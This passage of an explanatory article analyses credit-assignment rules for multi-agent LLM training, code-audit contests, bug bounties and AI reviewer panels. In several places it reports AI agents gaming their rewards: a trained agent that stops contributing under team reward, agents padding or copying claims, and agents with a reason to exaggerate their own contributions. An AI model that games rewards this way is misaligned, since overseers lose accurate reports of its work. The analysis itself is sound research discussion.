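| Shapley credit | 9.2 | 58.4 | 15.9 | 20.1 |

Training with Shapley credit raised F1 by about half in groups of four. In groups of eight, a size the agents had not trained in, F1 was only 0.6 points higher than the untrained model's, although precision was still much higher, at 49.7 per cent against 33.9.

Rewarding each agent for its own success more than doubled its F1 when it worked alone, but made groups of these agents perform worse. This happened because adding a claim raises the expected F1 when the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current F1. An agent whose own list has an F1 of 4 per cent therefore gains from any claim with more than a 2 per cent chance of being true, but a group with an F1 of 10 per cent loses from any claim with less than a 5 per cent chance.

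A reward for recall alone has no such limit, because it does not penalise false claims. When the researchers rewarded agents for their own recall, the number of claims per run rose from 0.8 to 36 and precision fell from 34 to 5 per cent. A penalty for false claims had the opposite effect. With a penalty half as large as the reward for a true claim, an agent should report only claims it believes have at least a one-in-three chance of being true. Agents in a group this weak are rarely that confident, so they also stopped reporting many correct findings.

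Shapley credit halves the reward for copying a finding but doesn't remove it. He and colleagues say that it removes the incentive to copy, because agents that report the same finding have to share the credit. But in the example with three agents, the one with only false claims could copy finding 2 and gain 0.125, which the agent that found it would lose. This happens because the calculation values each agent's claims as written, regardless of what the agent would have found alone. Using the claims as written also keeps the amount of computation small, since four agents form 16 groups and scoring a group only means combining lists that already exist.

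Under the citation rule, a copier that cites the original message returns half of its share to the author, leaving the author with three quarters of the finding's value and the copier with a quarter. But the copier keeps its full share if it cites nobody, so the rule rewards it for hiding its source. The experiments don't show that citations helped. In a version of the task that divided the passages among the agents, F1 rose by 3.0 points after 20 steps with the rule and by 2.5 without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

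### Agents that stop contributing

Rewarding every agent for the team's result can also teach one of them to do nothing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs of agents that take turns on mathematics problems. One plans and checks progress, and the other carries out the steps. An existing training method called ReMA gives every turn the same credit for the final answer. Under ReMA, the second agent often left its replies blank, or copied or summarised what the planner had written.

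To measure influence, the researchers hid one message from the model and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. The second agent's influence fell towards zero during training. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems fell from 75.0 per cent before training to 74.4 per cent after. Instructions not to give trivial replies raised accuracy only to 75.6 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues trace much of the problem to ReMA's training formula, which divides the learning signal by the number of turns. Each turn in a correct solution therefore gets a weight of one half if the solution takes two turns, but a quarter if it takes four. Runs with a lazy agent tend to be shorter, so training favours them. This problem is separate from GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

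Removing the division by turns helped but didn't solve the problem, so the researchers also rewarded influence. For each message, they measure how much the log-probability of the next message changes when the model can't see the earlier one, then average this change over messages with a similar meaning from other attempts. They call the measure "Shapley-inspired", but it averages over similar messages, not over groups of agents.

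Scoring a message by how much hiding it changes what comes next should still give a copier less credit than Shapley values based on the reports as written. Hiding a copied message changes little, because the planner's original is still visible. Hiding the original makes the copy much less likely, so the planner gets a high score. But a message can be influential without being useful. A convincing mistake also changes what comes next, and only the reward for the final answer counts against it.

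The full method also lets the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 58.4 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks. A single agent trained with GRPO averaged 55.1, and the lazy pair trained with ReMA averaged 52.0. Without the influence reward, accuracy fell from 52.3 to 45.3 per cent on a set of olympiad problems and from 62.5 to 52.5 on a smaller set of competition problems.

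### Cheaper substitutes for the full calculation

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner assigns research tasks to workers that use search tools. Part of each worker's reward is the accuracy of the team's answer minus its accuracy after the method masks that worker's contribution. The name refers to Shapley values, but this part of the reward is a leave-one-out calculation, because it compares the full team with only one smaller group per worker.

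In experiments with Qwen3-8B, teams using the method averaged 32.6 on four benchmarks, against 30.8 for the best rival method. On one of them, MuSiQue, the score was 47.0 without individual credit, 48.0 with credit for workers only, 47.6 with credit for the planner only and 50.8 with both.

After training, 13 per cent of the calls to workers helped the answer and 4 per cent harmed it. The other 83 per cent made no difference when the method masked them one at a time. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that many of these calls are redundant or neutral. But if two workers found the same essential fact, masking either one alone would change nothing, so neither would get credit even though the team needed one of them.

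Hua and colleagues let the agents estimate their own contributions and negotiate payments, without training them. They tested this method in Escape Room, in a battle game with four heroes, and in a simulated software company. Their printed formula also reduces to leave-one-out, because it uses the same marginal contribution for every group. In Escape Room, that would entitle each agent to all 9 units of the joint gain, so the agents have to negotiate how to split it.

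In the game, the agents became more willing to protect and heal one another, even though this earned them less than attacking. The software company's results were more mixed. For a small calculator program, a benchmark based on code, decisions, documents and fixes put the chief technology officer's contribution at 5 to 12 per cent and the programmer's at 31 to 47 per cent, but each received 25 per cent. Agents that estimate their own contributions also have a reason to exaggerate them.

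Only the proposal by Yang and colleagues calculates Shapley values from new runs for each group, and they have not tested it. The main obstacle is the number of groups, which doubles with every additional agent. They suggest reducing this number by sampling random orders of the agents and averaging each agent's marginal contribution over the sample. The table shows roughly how many runs each method needs to divide the credit for one answer.

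| Agents | Leave-one-out | 100 random orders | Every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 400 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 1,048,576 |

Sampling doesn't reduce computation for small teams, but it is essential for large ones. If every marginal contribution lies between zero and the full value of the answer, sampling 100 orders estimates each agent's share with a standard error of at most 5 per cent of that value. The agents may also write something different on each run, which adds error.

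Training repeats this calculation for a great many answers. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest calculating Shapley values only on occasional batches and training a smaller model to predict the shares for the rest. Credit on those remaining batches would then depend on how well the smaller model detects copying.

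## Code-audit contests and panels of AI reviewers

When many reviewers search the same program, several often report the same flaw. The organisers of code-audit contests have written formulas for paying for duplicate reports. Code4rena, one of the best-known platforms, held contests on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Independent researchers called wardens searched a sponsor's code for flaws and divided a prize pool.

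### Code4rena's formula for a shared finding

Under the rules in Code4rena's *Awarding*, a high-severity flaw is worth 10 shares to a warden who is the only one to report it. If n submissions report it, each earns

10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ / n

shares. For a medium-severity flaw, 3 replaces the 10. The prize pool is then divided in proportion to everyone's shares.

Dividing by n alone would split the finding's value equally, as the Shapley value does. The factor 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ also shrinks the total with every duplicate. Code4rena says it aims to reward unique findings and to stop people profiting from fake identities. The worked examples in its *Historical info* use a milder factor of 0.9. Two rival platforms also use 0.9. CodeHawks' *Payouts* includes it in the formula, and Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* awards 4.5 points each to two finders of a high-severity flaw and 2.7 each to three, which fits the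 same factor.

The penalty works on a lone finder, who drops from 10 shares to 8.5 by reporting the flaw twice. It fails as soon as one honest rival has found the same flaw:

| Names the cheat uses | Cheat's shares (factor 0.85) | Rival's shares (factor 0.85) | Cheat's shares (factor 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 4.82 | 2.41 | 5.40 |
| 3 | 4.61 | 1.54 | 5.47 |
| 4 | 4.18 | 1.04 | 5.25 |

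By entering under a second name, the cheat gets two thirds of a total that has shrunk by only 15 per cent, and the rival bears the loss.

The cheat does even better in money than in shares, because the pool is fixed and each share is worth more when there are fewer of them. Suppose a third warden is the only one to find another high-severity flaw, worth 10 shares. The cheat then gets 23.0 per cent of the pool using one name, 28.0 per cent using two and 28.5 per cent using three. As the cheat goes from one name to three, the rival's part falls from 23.0 to 9.5 per cent, and the third warden, who had no part in the cheating, also gains.

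Lowering the factor to 0.75 would stop a warden with one rival from gaining by reporting the same flaw under a second name, but preventing that gain against any number of rivals takes a factor of 0.5. Five honest finders of a serious flaw would then receive 0.625 shares between them, out of a possible 10, so wardens would have little reason to report anything they expected others to find.

### What a better-written report earns

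For each high- or medium-severity flaw, Code4rena selects one submission for the published audit report and raises its shares by 30 per cent. In the platform's example of a flaw with three finders, the one whose submission is selected gets $1,040 and the other two get $800 each.

A report can earn the full extra $240 by being only slightly clearer than the others. But the other finders keep most of their money, whereas a winner-take-all rule would have given the same warden the whole $2,640. Wardens also have little chance to undercut one another as long as they can't read each other's reports during the contest, and Code4rena has sponsors agree not to leak findings before it ends.

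Larger differences between duplicates have a larger effect on the reward. A warden who finds the flaw but misses its most serious consequence may get 25, 50 or 75 per cent of a full share, at the judge's discretion.

The platform's bonuses for top competitors come closer to winner-take-all. One gives 10 per cent of the pool for high- and medium-severity findings to the warden who scores highest for rare findings. If the pool were $100,000 and the top two wardens scored 5.5 and 5 points, the first would receive the whole $10,000 bonus.

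If an AI judge chose the best report, the bonus might reward rewriting reports more than finding bugs. *Position*, a paper arguing against automated peer review, reports that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers.

Code4rena announced in 2026 that it was closing. AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’* reports that Immunefi, another security company, was taking on Code4rena's clients and researchers. According to bitbank's Japanese notice, *Web3監査大手Code4rena、サービス終了発表*, the service was due to end late in the second quarter, and contests already under way would run to completion.

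### Paying only the first reporter

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of security flaws. Many bounties pay only the first person to report each flaw. If two researchers report the same flaw a minute apart, the first gets the full payment, even though the earlier report gave the company only one extra minute of warning.

Under this rule, duplicate reports earn nothing, whether they are copied from someone else or submitted by the same person under another name. The rule also gets urgent flaws reported quickly. Code4rena adopted a version of it for critical flaws in live code, where only reports that meet special conditions for prompt reporting can be paid.

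Checking a report takes time, during which a rival may claim the bounty. If a rival has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the same flaw in any given hour, a researcher who spends three more hours confirming it has a 27 per cent chance of losing the bounty. The researcher may therefore do better to send the report unchecked.

The cost of writing a report used to discourage people from sending ones that were unlikely to be valid. If a report costs $100 to write and the bounty is $1,000, sending it is profitable only when its chance of being valid exceeds 10 per cent. If an AI model can write it for $1, the break-even chance falls to 0.1 per cent, and the company may have to read a thousand reports to find one real flaw.

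Companies described this kind of flood in 2026. The software company Elastic used to receive 600 to 850 bounty reports a year, then saw a huge increase in AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports they eventually close as merely informative or not applicable. Google stopped accepting new product vulnerability reports to its open-source bounty after October 1, with exceptions such as supply-chain flaws. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) quotes Google's warning that the "vast majority" of automated reports were worthless.

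The Internet Bug Bounty also paused new submissions, according to SecurityWeek. Splunk lists other affected programs, including the paid bounty of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, but cautions that AI may not have caused every rise in reports. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Tony Lee of HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, acknowledges "real short-term challenges" but argues that the pressure has made HackerOne more efficient.

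Audit contests have tried to exclude such reports. An older version of the rules in CodeHawks' *What is a finding?* disqualifies anyone suspected of submitting findings based mainly on an AI's answer, and anyone whose findings are more than 85 per cent invalid. Someone with one valid finding can therefore submit five invalid ones but not six. The rule deters people who have winnings to lose, but an entrant with no valid findings forfeits nothing and can try again under another name.

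Google also now prefers concise reports that contain a reproducer (a file or program that triggers the bug) and whatever else is needed to confirm it, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Staff can run the reproducer instead of weighing an argument. Such reports leave out the explanation that Code4rena's bonus pays for, but language models have made explanations easy to produce.

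### What does an eighth AI reviewer add?

Scientific conferences also ask several people to review the same work, and researchers have begun to test AI models as reviewers. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared panels of up to eight language models with the recorded human reviews of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. The models came from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

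A single model's scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as another human's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their pooled reviews missed 33 to 47 per cent of the weaknesses that people had raised.

The models tended to be wrong about the same papers. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. A standard formula shows why this matters. If n reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, their average score is as accurate as the average of

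n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With ρ = 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the figures are:

| Reviewers on the panel | Equivalent number of independent reviewers | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 2.58 | 0.08 |

The total never exceeds 3.33, however many reviewers join. If each reviewer costs $10, the eighth adds about a twelfth as much as the first for the same price. All eight are interchangeable, so equal pay is a fair way to divide the money among them, but hiring the later ones at full price is wasteful.

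Counting the votes equally is the same mistake. At this correlation, eight reviewers provide less information than three independent ones would, so a unanimous verdict should not be treated as eight separate confirmations.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that after the AI reviewers read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a further test, nine AI decision-makers read a paper's reviews and recommended accepting or rejecting it. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2 per cent of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8 per cent when they read human ones.

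Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None made the reviewers' judgements independent while also improving the panel's scores. Choosing better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models, found that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors even when they come from different companies and have different designs.

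These comparisons measure the models against human judgement, which can be wrong. The 33 to 47 per cent figure also excludes valid concerns that the models raised and the human reviewers missed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than unusually good human ones on every measure they could construct. Even if that is right, it concerns the quality of a single review, and eight nearly identical excellent reviews are worth little more than one.

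### Paying for findings that nobody else made

An alternative to a flat fee is to count the new valid findings that each reviewer adds. Suppose three reviewers read a paper with four serious flaws. Ana finds flaws 1, 2 and 3, Ben finds 1, 2 and 4, and Cleo finds only 1 and 2. Without bonuses, four rules would divide the money as follows:

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 33% | 33% | 33% |
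| Code4rena's formula | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| First reporter only, in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Only findings that nobody else made | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Ana and Ben did equally good work, but paying the first reporter gives Ana three times as much because she went first. Paying only for unique findings removes the effect of order. But like leave-one-out, it pays nothing for duplicated work, so if everyone expects the others to find the obvious problems, nobody has a reason to report them.

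Measured this way, a strong AI reviewer can add very little to what the others find. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) recorded which paragraphs of each paper different models commented on. On average, all the models flagged the same 9.43 paragraphs per paper, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 0.73 that no other model did. At most 7 per cent of the paragraphs it flagged were therefore unique to it. Location is a rough measure, since two models can raise different problems in the same paragraph, and a comment on a paragraph that no other model flagged may be mistaken.

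Code4rena once applied the same principle to automated tools. It devoted the first hour of each audit to a "bot race" and shared the winning bot's report with all the wardens. Issues that the best tools had found earned no awards, so wardens were paid only for what they added. The organiser of an AI review panel could similarly run one cheap model first and reward later reviewers only for what it missed.

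Someone still has to decide which findings are valid. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 comments on 82 papers from Nature-family journals, about nine and a half minutes per comment. Their judgments show why counting unchecked comments would be misleading. According to figures Carnegie Mellon University published for the study, 82 to 86 per cent of comments from three AI reviewers were factually correct, compared with 92 per cent for the top-rated human reviewers. The AI reviewers' comments were, on average, more significant.

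Planted errors are easier to check because the organisers already know what they are. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) reports a test in which four models reviewed 200 published articles, first in their original form and then with one methodological or statistical flaw inserted in each. The models caught between 17.0 and 60.5 per cent of the flaws. They recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6 per cent of their reviews of the original articles, so a harsh verdict was weak evidence that a reviewer could find a real error. However, a reviewer trained on planted flaws may learn to find only the kinds that organisers know how to plant.

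Rewarding the number of new findings would also encourage longer lists. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found a median of 36 concerns per GPT review and 11 per human review. GPT covered more of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, but this advantage largely disappeared after adjusting for length.

Reviewers might also look for problems where others don't bother to look. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that the latest GPT and Claude models take more than half of their criticisms from papers' appendices, compared with 8.4 per cent for human reviewers in earlier years. Paying reviewers for problems that only they notice would strengthen this tendency, and many of the resulting criticisms could be valid but trivial.

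Asking for new findings uncovers real ones. Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, had a model generate concerns about ten conference papers. Independent attempts covered 44.9 per cent of the issues that the papers' actual reviewers had raised. Removing duplicates and asking for replacements raised this to 78.7 per cent but took 3.6 times as many requests. Shortening a list of 256 concerns to 32 was harder. A selector with access to the human reviews kept all of the list's coverage, 79.3 per cent when weighted by seriousness. Selectors that had only the paper to go on kept 40 to 44 per cent. An author or judge who receives the long list has the same difficulty finding the points that matter.

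Code4rena responded to long lists of minor findings by capping what it paid for them. Each warden put all low-severity issues into a single report, and only the three best reports earned money. A warden could not earn as much from a hundred minor findings as from one serious flaw, but a report judged slightly worse than the third-best earned nothing.
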